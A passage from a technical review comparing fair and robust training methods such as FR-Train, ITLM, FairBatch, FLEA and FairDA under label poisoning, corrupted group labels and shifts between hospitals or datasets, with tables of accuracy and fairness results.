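A simpler approach is to discard suspicious examples and then apply an ordinary fairness method to the rest. This often failed in the 2020 tests, and the 2021 study shows more clearly when it fails. That study used ITLM to clean the data, and ITLM was again given the true share of clean labels. The fairness method was either a covariance penalty or FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears in the training batches.

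The table shows the results after flipping 10% of the labels in one group. The parity columns give the largest difference, in percentage points, between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. The equalized odds column gives the same difference among people with the same true label.

| | Synthetic data, accuracy | Synthetic data, parity | COMPAS, parity | COMPAS, equalized odds |
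|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 60.0% | 30.0 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| ITLM only | 71.9% | 28.7 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| FairBatch only | 52.6% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| ITLM, then FairBatch | 70.4% | 6.7 | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| ITLM, then covariance penalty | 68.8% | 4.4 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| FR-Train | 70.6% | 7.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |

On the synthetic data, FairBatch without cleaning made the classifier fairer but seven points less accurate than ordinary training did. Cleaning the data first avoided this loss. ITLM followed by FairBatch was about as accurate as FR-Train and slightly closer to parity, without using any trusted labels. FR-Train was better when the goal was equalized odds, with a difference of 4.6 points compared with 10.8 and 8.0 for the two-step methods.

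On COMPAS, cleaning the data with ITLM before running FairBatch raised the difference in equalized odds from 9.3 points to 31.5. The size of the groups is a likely reason. Women make up about a fifth of the people in COMPAS, so if the attack targeted them, poisoning 10% of all labels would affect about half of theirs. The classifier would then have no basis for separating the women's true labels from the false ones. If the true labels have the higher loss, ITLM discards them, and FairBatch trains on the remaining data.

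When the label flips were not confined to one group, the two-step methods were about as fair on COMPAS as FR-Train. Their differences in equalized odds were 6.4 and 7.4 points, and FR-Train's was 7.4. FR-Train's advantage was its accuracy of 62.0%. Ordinary logistic regression had fallen to 50.3%, and ITLM alone reached 53.6%. So the argument against separate steps, that a cleaning method can't tell poisoning from bias, applies much better to attacks on a small group than to label errors in general.

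Cleaning may also work better if it takes fairness into account. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) corrects labels instead of discarding examples. It prioritizes labels that a set of classifiers confidently disagrees with and whose correction would bring the groups' base rates closer together. In tests with several levels of added noise, it reconstructed the original labels better than other correction methods. Models trained on its corrected labels also scored 150% higher on demographic parity, on average, than models trained on the noisy ones. The parity gain is less surprising than the better reconstruction, because the method prefers corrections that increase parity. If the true base rates differ, that preference could introduce new errors.

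### Equalized odds and heavier poisoning

FR-Train's 2020 results for equalized odds appear to come from unpoisoned data, since logistic regression's accuracies match those in the tests with clean labels. The results show that the version with Y as an input works, but not that it withstands false labels.

The 2021 rerun tested this combination. With the flips in one group, FR-Train reduced the difference in equalized odds on the synthetic data from 40.5 points to 4.6 and raised accuracy from 60.0% to 71.5%. On COMPAS, it reduced the difference from 66.8 points to 8.1 and raised accuracy from 51.3% to 61.1%. The false values of Y that reach the fairness discriminator evidently did less damage than the design would suggest, at least when they made up 10% of the training labels.

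Roh and colleagues also raised the poisoned share from 10% to as much as 40%, but only on synthetic data. Flipping 40% of the labels is a severe attack. If two groups are equally large and all the flips are in one of them, 80% of that group's labels become false. A method trained only on those labels would fit them best by learning the opposite of the truth for that group, so trusted labels should be most valuable here. In the 2021 study, the share ranged only from 10% to 20%, again on synthetic data, and the ranking of FR-Train, ITLM and logistic regression hardly changed. How well FR-Train performs on heavily poisoned real data is still an open question.

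### Replications and other kinds of corruption

No independent replication of the COMPAS and Adult results seems to exist. The 2021 rerun comes from FR-Train's authors, and *Final Project* used only synthetic data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) reuses the attack on one group, but uses it to test an addition to FairBatch. In results the paper calls preliminary, the addition improved accuracy on the poisoned data with similar fairness.

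*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies fair training on data from several sources, some of them corrupted. It is the closest thing to an outside comparison, but it excludes FR-Train because FR-Train needs validation data that are guaranteed to be clean. Its experiments are still useful here because they cover many kinds of corruption, whereas FR-Train's tests cover only label flips.

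One of the attacks flips the recorded group instead of the label. Suppose a lender approves 30 percentage points more men than women, the groups are equally large, and 40% of the records give the wrong sex. The people recorded as men are then 60% men and 40% women, and vice versa for those recorded as women, so the measured gap is only 6 points. A fairness discriminator trained on these records would detect about one twenty-fifth of the information that the decisions actually carry about sex, and would put little pressure on the classifier to change. FR-Train's robustness discriminator can't correct this, because the classifier controls only the predictions, and the example weights affect only the classification loss.

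Iofinova and colleagues' method, FLEA, looks for such corruption by comparing every pair of sources. It estimates how much any classifier's accuracy and parity gap could differ between the two, and adds the difference in group sizes. To estimate the parity part, it trains a classifier to predict "man" for men and "woman" for women in one source, and the opposite in the other. No classifier can do both if the two sources are clean. But if someone has flipped the recorded sex in one source, the two tasks become the same, and the classifier succeeds to the extent that the other columns reveal sex.

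With five sources, FLEA keeps the three that have the closest neighbours. If three sources are clean, each resembles the other two, while a corrupted source can resemble at most one other corrupted source. FLEA therefore keeps a corrupted source only if it also resembles the clean ones, in which case it does little harm.

Iofinova and colleagues split each dataset into five sources and let an attacker alter two. They tried eleven attacks, including one that changed nothing. The table gives the lowest accuracy and the widest parity gap between men and women across the attacks, for a logistic regression with a parity penalty:

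| | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sources | 63.1% | 21.1 | 66.2% | 22.4 |
| Sources kept by FLEA | 65.9% | 5.5 | 70.2% | 2.1 |
| The three clean sources | 66.2% | 3.8 | 70.3% | 1.8 |

Corrupting the data harmed fairness much more than accuracy, although the worst case for each may come from a different attack. The accuracies on Adult are all below the 76% that a constant prediction would achieve, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a well-tuned model would lose. A fair classifier trained against a discriminator gave qualitatively similar results.

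Flipping every label in two of the five sources made 40% of the labels false but had only a small effect on accuracy for Adult and COMPAS. Those errors were spread evenly across groups, and most labels were still correct. FR-Train's attack changed a quarter as many labels but concentrated them in one group, and adversarial debiasing lost 20 points on Adult. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that FR-Train's results depend heavily on where the false labels are and its advantage may be smaller when errors are spread evenly.

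FLEA does not need trusted labels, but it requires the source of each record to be known, and more than half of the sources must be clean. If the lender can find a set of labels to trust, FR-Train can work with a single pool of records, and its design does not require most of them to be correct.

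## What FR-Train requires: clean data and a specific architecture

A lender that wants to use FR-Train has to collect a set of trusted labels and train its classifier alongside two discriminators. The labels cost less than one might expect. But much of FR-Train's advantage seems to come from the clean data itself, which simpler methods can also use.

### How small the clean set can be

On the synthetic data, Roh and colleagues tried clean sets of 10%, 5% and 0.1% of the training data. With 5%, FR-Train achieved about as good a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness on poisoned data as on clean data. With 0.1%, the clean set harmed training. The dataset had 2,000 examples, so 0.1% is at most two, too few for a discriminator to learn much from. They tested no size between 0.1% and 5%, so the smallest useful set could be from a few examples to about 100.

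Lowering the robustness weight λ_r from 0.4 to 0.1 removed the harm. Roh and colleagues suggest this for cases where the clean set is tiny or missing, but it works by removing most of the defence. At λ_r = 0, FR-Train is close to adversarial debiasing, which lost four points of accuracy when they poisoned the synthetic data.

Still, being able to reduce the influence of a poor clean set helps. RML, an earlier method also tested in the FR-Train experiments, weights the training examples to lower the loss on a clean set, but has no setting for reducing that set's influence. On the poisoned synthetic data, its accuracy fell from 86.9% with a 10% clean set to 83.0% with 0.5% and 71.4% with 0.1%. Logistic regression with no defence reached 81.9%.

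### Labels from crowd workers

Roh and colleagues built the clean sets for COMPAS and Adult by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. Workers read a person's attributes and judged, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether the person would reoffend within two years (COMPAS) or earned at least $50,000 (Adult). Workers learned the task through quizzes. Roh and colleagues also used some questions to identify poor performers and dropped their answers. The label was positive if the average of up to 11 answers exceeded 2.5.

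Each answer cost 3 cents, and a label cost at most 33 cents. The clean sets were 5% of the training data, or at most 360 people for COMPAS and 2,260 for Adult. Labeling them at that price comes to at most about $120 for COMPAS and $750 for Adult, before fees and the extra questions.

FR-Train did nearly as well with these labels as with the original ones:

| Clean set | COMPAS, DI | COMPAS, accuracy | Adult, DI | Adult, accuracy |
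|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | 0.85 | 67.0% | 0.85 | 80.9% |
| Original labels | 0.90 | 67.4% | 0.86 | 80.9% |

This is surprising because the crowd labels were not very accurate. With 11 answers per person, they were about as accurate as a logistic regression trained on the original labels, which scored 65.9% on COMPAS and 80.4% on Adult. So roughly a third of the "clean" COMPAS labels disagreed with the records, while the attack had changed only 10% of the training labels.

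This is probably because the crowd made a different kind of error. In effect, the crowd is a second classifier that never learned from the poisoned records. A worker who sees only a few attributes will give the more likely answer. If 70% of some type of defendant reoffend, a crowd that marks all of them as reoffending is wrong about 30% of them, but a classifier that copies the crowd makes the best possible decisions for that type.

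Crowd workers may be prejudiced, though, and averaging their answers does not necessarily remove the bias. Suppose each of 11 workers independently marks 55% of men and 45% of women as likely to reoffend, with sex the only reason for the difference. A majority vote then marks 63% of men and 37% of women, widening the gap from 10 points to about 27. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that when workers share a bias, the gap after a majority vote can grow with the square root of the number of workers. In their simulation, workers judged one group somewhat less accurately than the other, and majority voting amplified the bias when there were fewer than 15 workers. With more workers, the gap approached the one in the true labels. FR-Train uses 11 answers, which is in the range where majority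 voting amplified the bias, although it averages graded answers instead of counting votes.

Singer and colleagues' correction, FairCrowd, requires a different share of votes for a positive label in each group. They tested it on crowd predictions for 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data. Applied to a majority vote, it could limit the gap between Black and other defendants to as little as one point, with little effect on the labels' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the positive class. A clean set with equal base rates would also remove the conflict between FR-Train's two discriminators under demographic parity. But some of its labels would then be chosen for fairness rather than accuracy.

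Crowdsourcing is less suited to tasks such as labeling whether a borrower repaid a loan, because crowd workers can only guess from the application. A lender with payment records would do better to have its staff recheck a few hundred of them.

### Training on the clean set alone

If the lender has a few hundred trusted labels, it could simply train an ordinary fair classifier on those and ignore the rest. Roh and colleagues tried this with the same crowdsourced sets:

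| Method and training data | COMPAS, DI | COMPAS, accuracy | Adult, DI | Adult, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label Bias Correction, poisoned data | 0.84 | 67.1% | 0.76 | 79.2% |
| Label Bias Correction, clean set only | 0.80 | 64.7% | 0.80 | 79.9% |
| Fairness Constraints, poisoned data | 0.79 | 61.2% | 0.74 | 80.1% |
| Fairness Constraints, clean set only | 0.80 | 64.7% | 0.76 | 75.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing, poisoned data | 0.81 | 57.0% | 0.76 | 56.3% |
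| Adversarial debiasing, clean set only | 0.76 | 64.6% | 0.68 | 69.3% |
| FR-Train, both | 0.85 | 67.0% | 0.85 | 80.9% |

They conclude that the clean set is too small to train on and gives worse results than the full data. Their own figures don't support this when the full data is poisoned. In four of the six comparisons, the small clean set gave higher accuracy than the full poisoned set, and only Label Bias Correction on COMPAS did worse on both measures with the clean set.

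On Adult, Label Bias Correction had a DI of 0.795 and an accuracy of 79.9% using only the clean set. FR-Train's accuracy was one point higher in the main experiment, but slightly lower, at 79.6%, when averaged over ten random seeds. FR-Train was fairer in both cases, with DIs of 0.85 and 0.87. So the second discriminator and the other 95% of the data improved DI on Adult but added hardly any accuracy. On COMPAS, they raised accuracy by between half a point and two points, depending on which FR-Train result one uses, and again improved DI somewhat.

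The need for clean data affects how to interpret FR-Train's comparison with adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset. Giving adversarial debiasing the clean set and nothing else recovers 13 of the 20 points of accuracy it lost to poisoning, although its disparate impact (DI) drops to 0.68.

### When the clean set has the same errors

In 2021, Roh and colleagues tested what happens to FR-Train on COMPAS if its validation set is no cleaner than its training data. They flipped 10% of the labels in both. In one version they then cleaned the validation set with ITLM, which discards the examples with the highest loss:

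| Validation set | Accuracy | Difference in equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.0% | 7.4 |
| Flipped, then cleaned with ITLM | 53.1% | 8.7 |
| Flipped | 50.2% | 7.3 |

Ordinary logistic regression scored 50.3% on the same data, so FR-Train gave no protection when its validation set was corrupted. Automatic cleaning recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, but FR-Train was still no more accurate than always predicting "no new arrest".

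These flips were chosen to reduce accuracy, and they probably followed the same pattern in both sets. In the earlier example, 90% of one type of applicant repay, but the tampered records show 50%. If the validation set also shows 50%, a classifier that fits the false records already matches it, and the robustness discriminator has nothing to detect. The crowdsourced set had far more errors and still worked well, but its errors had no connection with the attack. For FR-Train, then, the number of wrong labels in the reference set matters less than whether they are wrong in the same way as the training labels. A lender that draws its "clean" set from the tampered database and checks it only lightly could end up with no defence.

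### Group membership has to be right as well

FR-Train assumes that the lender knows everyone's group, and errors in the group labels weaken its fairness discriminator. Results from *FairSplit* (2026), which presents a fairness method for image classifiers, show what such errors might do. On face photographs, ordinary training produced a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. The method reduced the gap to 28.0 points with 30% of the group labels missing, and to 28.3 with 10% of them wrong. With 30% wrong, the gap was 53.1 points, no better than with ordinary training.

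FairSplit's exact figures won't apply to FR-Train, but a lender that is unsure of an applicant's group should probably still leave the field blank instead of guessing from a first name. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) similarly uses the image-and-text network CLIP only to estimate how many group labels are wrong, not to relabel anyone. It reports that training directly on the group labels CLIP predicts does not guarantee fairness.

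### Three networks and their settings

FR-Train's other requirement is that the lender replace its existing training procedure. The lender can still choose the classifier's layers, and once training ends it can throw both discriminators away and use the classifier like any other. So "specific architecture" slightly overstates the restriction.

Roh and colleagues describe a complicated replacement. They pre-train the classifier, alternate the steps, keep the fairness discriminator frozen until the classifier reaches a certain accuracy, and use a different optimization method for the discriminators than for the classifier. The user also has to choose λ_f, λ_r and the threshold in the formula for the example weights.

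The FR-Train experiments set λ_r to a small value such as 0.1 for clean data and to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for poisoned data. A lender usually doesn't know which kind of data it has, unlike an experimenter who flipped the labels. The lender can't safely choose λ_r by measuring accuracy on held-out records, because those may contain false labels too. It could measure accuracy on the clean set instead, but then it would be using the same few hundred labels to train the discriminator and to choose the settings, which makes overfitting more likely.

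The classifier must also learn from gradients, because the discriminators can influence it only through them. This rules out ordinary decision trees and random forests. Many companies prefer gradient-boosted trees for tables of customer data. These could work in principle, since each new tree fits the gradient at the current predictions, but someone would have to write that training procedure.

*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021), a survey that two of FR-Train's authors co-wrote, calls the need to replace or heavily modify training "a major downside" of methods like FR-Train. It adds that adversarial training may not easily converge, and recommends re-weighting or selecting examples as more convenient.

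### Fair and robust sample selection

Roh and colleagues, the same four researchers who designed FR-Train, followed that route in 2021. Their method changes only which examples the model learns from, not the model or its loss. After 100 ordinary passes through the data, it makes a new selection of examples at the start of each pass.

Let τ be the share of labels that are correct, n the number of records and ℓ_i the classifier's current loss on record i. Set p_i to 1 to keep a record and 0 to drop it. The task is to

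maximize Σ (ℓ_max − ℓ_i) p_i,

where ℓ_max is the highest loss of any record, subject to two kinds of limit. The selection may contain at most τn records. And among the selected records with label y, group a may make up at most a share s_{y,a}. (The paper first states the goal as minimizing the total loss. With upper limits only, the best answer to that would be to select nobody.)

The first limit, which comes from ITLM, would by itself discard the smallest group's correct records along with the false ones. The second limit is meant to prevent this.

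Together, these limits make the problem a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items that fit within several limits. Solving it exactly on every pass would take too long, so Roh and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It sorts the records by loss and goes down the list, keeping each one that breaks no limit. Sorting is the slowest part, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records.

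The limit on shares needs some slack, or the algorithm could never start, since the first man it selects would make up 100% of the selection. Write N for the number of records selected so far, N_y for those with label y and N_{y,a} for those that also belong to group a. The algorithm checks that

N + N_{y,a} − s_{y,a} N_y ≤ τn

for every label and group. While the selection is small, this allows almost anything. When it is full (N = τn), the formula reduces to the original limit.

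Suppose the lender has ten records and knows that two labels are false, so τn is 8, and every share is one half:

| Order by loss | Applicant | Recorded label | Label correct? | ITLM | With limits on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | repaid | yes | keep | keep |
| 2 | Man | defaulted | yes | keep | keep |
| 3 | Woman | repaid | yes | keep | keep |
| 4 | Man | repaid | yes | keep | keep |
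| 5 | Woman | defaulted | yes | keep | keep |
| 6 | Man | defaulted | yes | keep | keep |
| 7 | Woman | repaid | yes | keep | keep |
| 8 | Man | defaulted | no | keep | drop |
| 9 | Man | repaid | no | drop | drop |
| 10 | Woman | defaulted | yes | drop | keep |

ITLM takes the first eight records, including one with a false label, and drops a woman whose record is correct but whom the classifier doesn't yet predict well. With the limits, adding record 8 would make three of the four selected defaulters men. The left side of the formula would be 8 + 3 − 2 = 9, which is over the limit. Record 9 also fails. Record 10 brings every group to one half and the left side to 8, so the algorithm keeps the record.

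The example works because the false labels come late. If records 7 and 8 changed places, the algorithm would accept the false label while an imbalance was still allowed, and then could not accept any more records. It would stop with seven records, five of them for men.

Weights partly correct this. Training weights each selected record by s_{y,a} N_y / N_{y,a}, so that each group has its intended influence even if the selection is unbalanced. In the version that goes wrong, the one woman among four defaulters would have a weight of 0.5 × 4 / 1 = 2, and each of the three men would have a weight of 0.67.

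In experiments on the synthetic data, the weights improved fairness much more than the limits on shares did. The difference in equalized odds was 6.4 points with the full method, 7.0 without the limits, and 23.3 without the weights. On COMPAS, removing either one raised the difference considerably, from 4.4 points to 11.0 without the limits and 15.2 without the weights.

The FairBatch rule updates the shares s_{y,a} after every pass. For equalized odds, it compares the two groups' average losses among people with the same label. If women who repaid have a higher average loss than men who repaid, the women's share goes up by a small step and the men's goes down by the same amount. The steps were between 0.0001 and 0.001, so moving a share from 50% to 60% takes 100 passes even with the largest step.

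### Accuracy, fairness and run time

Roh and colleagues compared sample selection with FR-Train for equalized odds, after an attack that flipped 10% of the labels without targeting a group:

| | Sample selection, accuracy | Sample selection, difference | FR-Train, accuracy | FR-Train, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 72.7% | 6.4 | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| Adult | 77.1% | 2.9 | 77.9% | 6.1 |
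| COMPAS | 52.1% | 4.4 | 62.0% | 7.4 |

On the synthetic data, sample selection was at least as accurate and fair as FR-Train, and it used no clean labels. On the Adult dataset, it was fairer and slightly less accurate, but neither method did much better than a constant prediction.

Sample selection failed on COMPAS. Its accuracy was 52.1%, slightly lower than that of always predicting "no new arrest", which would also have been perfectly fair by this measure. When the attack targeted one group, sample selection reached 54.5% accuracy but also lost its lead in fairness, with a difference of 8.4 points compared with FR-Train's 8.1.

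The ten-point gap in accuracy on COMPAS comes from the clean data, not the discriminators. Without a clean validation set, FR-Train was about as accurate as sample selection. FR-Train therefore offers no advantage over this simpler method unless the lender has trusted labels, which sample selection cannot use.

Neither sample selection nor FR-Train was faster on both datasets. On the synthetic data, sample selection took 45 seconds and FR-Train took 91. On COMPAS, sample selection took 241 seconds and FR-Train took 230, because selecting samples repeatedly is also slow.

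Sample selection has its own requirement, a value for τ. The experiments used the true value, but a lender would have to estimate it, and Roh and colleagues suggest cross-validation. If 20% of the labels are false and the lender assumes 10%, a full selection will contain at least half of the false ones, however well the method ranks them. There is also no proof that training converges, although Roh and colleagues had no trouble with this in practice and found FR-Train's results more erratic. Since sample selection uses no trusted data, the limits that Konstantinov and Lampert proved apply to it in full.

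### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on false labels still relies on clean data. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses 5,000 clean images out of 50,000, and 1,000 in a harder test, which is comparable to FR-Train's requirement. The method in Zhu, Zhang and Ren's *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) works with a broad class of classifiers but still needs a small set of expert-verified labels. Those labels can come from a noticeably different population, a case where FR-Train is weak. Zhu, Zhang and Ren applied their method to diagnosing pneumonia from medical images. Neither method is designed for fairness.

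Other methods do not need clean labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) trains a classifier against a simulated attacker. The method starts from a support vector machine, whose decision boundary depends on a limited number of influential training examples. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of a few examples chosen at random from the most influential ones, and the classifier takes one training step on the altered labels. Over repeated rounds, the classifier comes to depend less on any single label. The method can start from already poisoned data, and the paper also combines it with neural networks. But it aims only at accuracy, and an influential example may well be one of the few from a small group.

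*Step-E* (2025) removes high-loss examples during ordinary training. On an image dataset with human labelling errors, it raised accuracy from 43.3% to 50.4%, compared with 60.5% for training on correct labels. Because it selects examples by their loss, it probably has the same problem with small groups as ITLM.

Two methods for collaborative training try to address that problem directly, though with different ideas of fairness. *FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) aims for a shared model that works about equally well for every participant. Giving more weight to participants with a high loss helps those the model serves badly, but it also helps anyone who has poisoned their labels, so *FairMean* lets the weight rise with the loss only up to a maximum. In the paper's theory, the harm from an attack grows with the square of the share of poisoned participants. *Fairis* aims instead for fairness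 between groups of people, and tests its weighting rule with two ways of dividing the training among participants.

*GFLC* comes closest to meeting both of FR-Train's goals without either of its requirements. It needs no clean set, and it corrects the labels before training, so the lender can then use any classifier. The paper uses gradient-boosted trees, which FR-Train's standard procedure can't train. GFLC decides which labels to change by giving each record a score with three parts. The first, with a weight of 0.6, measures how much the label disagrees with those of the ten most similar records. The other two, with a weight of 0.2 each, measure a preliminary classifier's uncertainty about the record and how much changing the label would bring the groups' base rates together.

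The test used a million simulated bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with age as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the AUC of the final classifier on clean test data after label errors in the older group:

| Share of labels flipped | GFLC | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

GFLC also kept the DI close to 1 at every decision threshold, while Fair-OBNC's DI fell towards zero as the threshold rose. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it uses one configuration of GFLC but the average of 50 random configurations of Fair-OBNC.

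A more serious problem is that the test made GFLC's main assumption true. Before adding errors, the experimenters shuffled the age column, so that age had no connection with fraud and the true base rates were equal. GFLC changes enough labels to bring each group's base rate within 5% of the overall rate, whether or not those labels are false. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women repaid, the overall rate is 50% and the permitted range is 47.5% to 52.5%. GFLC would then mark eight of the men who repaid as defaulters and eight of the women who defaulted as having repaid, even if every record was correct.

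## Adversaries for fairness under shifted data and perturbed inputs

FR-Train protects a classifier against false training labels, but not against data from a new population or inputs altered at test time. Other methods combine fairness with these two kinds of robustness, and some use a second discriminator to do so.

### Discriminators for group and data source

Suppose the lender knows the sex of its borrowers in one country and expands to another, where the law forbids it to ask. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this case, FairDA, which has two discriminators.

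FairDA first estimates sex in the new market. An encoder and a predictor learn to recognize sex from the old market's records, while a source discriminator learns to identify which market a record came from using the encoder's output. The encoder is also trained to make this discriminator fail, so that the predictor is more likely to work in both markets. FairDA then trains the lender's classifier on the new market's data, with a separate encoder and a group discriminator that learns from the estimated sex. The source discriminator therefore affects the classifier only by improving the sex estimates, whereas FR-Train's robustness discriminator acts on the predictions directly.

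Liang and colleagues prove that the classifier can satisfy demographic parity for the true groups even if some estimates are wrong. Let q₁ be the share of men among the people FairDA labels as men, and q₀ the share of men among those it labels as women. If the errors are unrelated to R once the true sex is known, R has these distributions:

labelled men: q₁P_m + (1 − q₁)P_w, labelled women: q₀P_m + (1 − q₀)P_w,

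where P_m and P_w are its distributions among actual men and women. At the optimum the two mixtures are equal, so (q₁ − q₀)(P_m − P_w) = 0. Unless q₁ = q₀, P_m must equal P_w. (The paper instead requires only that q₁ differ from one half, which isn't enough. If 70% of applicants are men and the estimates are coin tosses, q₁ and q₀ are both 0.7.)

The assumption about errors is harder to meet. Liang and colleagues justify it by using separate encoders, but both encoders take the same record as input. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women work in manual trades, and the predictor labels all of these workers as men and everyone else as women. The classifier could approve 48 of the men and 2 of the women in manual trades, plus 16 of the other 20 men and 34 of the other 80 women. It would then approve 50% of each labelled group, so a discriminator on the decisions would detect no disparity,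 even though the classifier approves 64% of the men and 36% of the women.

In the experiments, the old and new markets were parts of the same dataset. The table compares FairDA with ordinary training, and gives the gaps in percentage points:

| New market, sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, aged 24 or over, sex | 67.7% → 66.1% | 12.8 → 5.0 | 13.7 → 4.2 |
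| COMPAS, aged 24 or over, race | 67.5% → 61.1% | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.3 → 9.6 |
| Adult, private sector, sex | 85.7% → 84.5% | 10.0 → 8.0 | 9.9 → 7.3 |
| Adult, outside the US, sex | 83.9% → 82.5% | 10.7 → 8.5 | 9.3 → 7.0 |
| Online comments, race | 76.1% → 73.9% | 10.8 → 8.5 | 11.8 → 6.9 |
| Celebrity photographs, sex | 86.4% → 86.3% | 13.2 → 10.4 | 23.7 → 18.9 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the group discriminator. In the first row, removing the source discriminator raised the parity gap only from 5.0 to 6.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The true positive gap rose more, from 4.2 to 7.7.

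The source discriminator might matter more in a new country, but it could also fail there. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* discusses a standard domain adaptation bound, which limits the error in the new domain using the error in the old one, a measure of how well classifiers can tell the domains apart, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach in both. The discriminator reduces only the second term. The third can stay large if, for example, an occupation is mostly male in one country and mostly female in the other, because no single rule based on occupation will recognize sex in both.

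*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) applies a similar idea to language. It trains a network to recognize gender from synthetic sentences or generated descriptions of people, then uses that network to make a classifier for real biographies fairer. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) uses altered copies of the inputs instead of a discriminator, and trains the model to be about equally consistent across those copies in every group.

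### COVID-19 screening at other hospitals

A stricter test is to train a fair classifier at one hospital and use it at others. Jenny Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) did this in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, with a network that predicts from blood tests and vital signs whether an emergency patient has COVID-19. The discriminator tries to identify which of seven ethnicity categories the patient belongs to from the predicted probability and the true label, so the training targets equalized odds.

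The classifier's loss has an extra term:

L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A.

The new term, L_P/L_A, is meant to push the classifier in the right direction early in training, when the discriminator is supposedly accurate and L_A is small. In the adversarial part, it effectively raises α by L_P/L_A², which is 17.5 when L_P = 0.7 and L_A = 0.2. But an untrained discriminator choosing among seven categories has a loss near ln 7 = 1.95, so with the same L_P the increase is only 0.18. The term therefore has a strong effect only if the discriminator becomes accurate at some point.

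The training data came from Oxford's hospitals and included 701 patients with a positive test. The researchers then tested the model on 72,223 later or outside patients. They measured unfairness by the standard deviation, across ethnic groups, of the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). In percentage points:

| Test patients | TPR spread, ordinary | TPR spread, with discriminator | FPR spread, ordinary | FPR spread, with discriminator |
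|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 9.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

The discriminator never lowered the AUC by more than 0.01. It reduced the TPR spread by about 40% in Oxford but hardly at all elsewhere.

These figures are uncertain because some groups were small. Only 25 of the positive training cases were Black patients and 22 were South Asian, so the discriminator had few examples to learn from. Bedfordshire's test data had 36 Black patients. At the hospital's overall rate, about four of them would have had COVID-19, so one missed case would change that group's TPR by about 25 percentage points.

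The team trained another model to treat hospitals alike, using pooled data from all four hospital groups. Its TPR spread across hospitals fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points and its FPR spread from 5.3 to 4.8, while its AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. The team tested this model only on held-out patients from the same hospitals, so the results don't show how it would perform at a new one. No model had discriminators for both ethnicity and hospital.

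### Chest X-ray models at other sites

Yuzhe Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, to predict three conditions or "no finding". They used six training methods, applied to age, sex, race, and sex and race combined, then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

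One method was DANN, Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial network, with demographic groups as the domains. The unfairness measure was the gap between groups in the rate of errors that leave a sick patient untreated. These errors are false positives for "no finding" and false negatives for the conditions.

At the home site, fairness methods worked well. Networks trained the ordinary way to predict an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. DANN and some other methods could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Networks whose features encoded more information about group membership also tended to be less fair, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples the paper reports.

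A model's fairness on data from its training source was a poor predictor of its fairness on data from other sources. Across the 16 combinations of prediction task and attribute, the correlation between the two was negative in five and weak in three more. It ranged from 0.98 when predicting fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, to −0.50 when predicting a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined as the attribute.

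A classifier's error rates can diverge between groups at a new site because the change affects one group more than another. A network trained on the CheXpert collection in California wrongly predicted "no finding" at about the same rate for sick men and sick women there. On the Boston images, this false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

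For use at new sites, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about group membership worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. Of the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap over 42 combinations of new site, task and attribute. This supports removing group information, though the reported p-values (down to 10⁻¹¹⁷) greatly overstate the certainty. A rank test on 42 settings can't produce p-values that small, so they must come from treating the 1,000 random resamples of those settings as separate observations.

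At the home site, networks with smaller error gaps for "no finding" also tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues add that when sex is a direct cause of disease, as in breast cancer, removing all trace of it would be wrong.

### Which kind of invariance survives a shift

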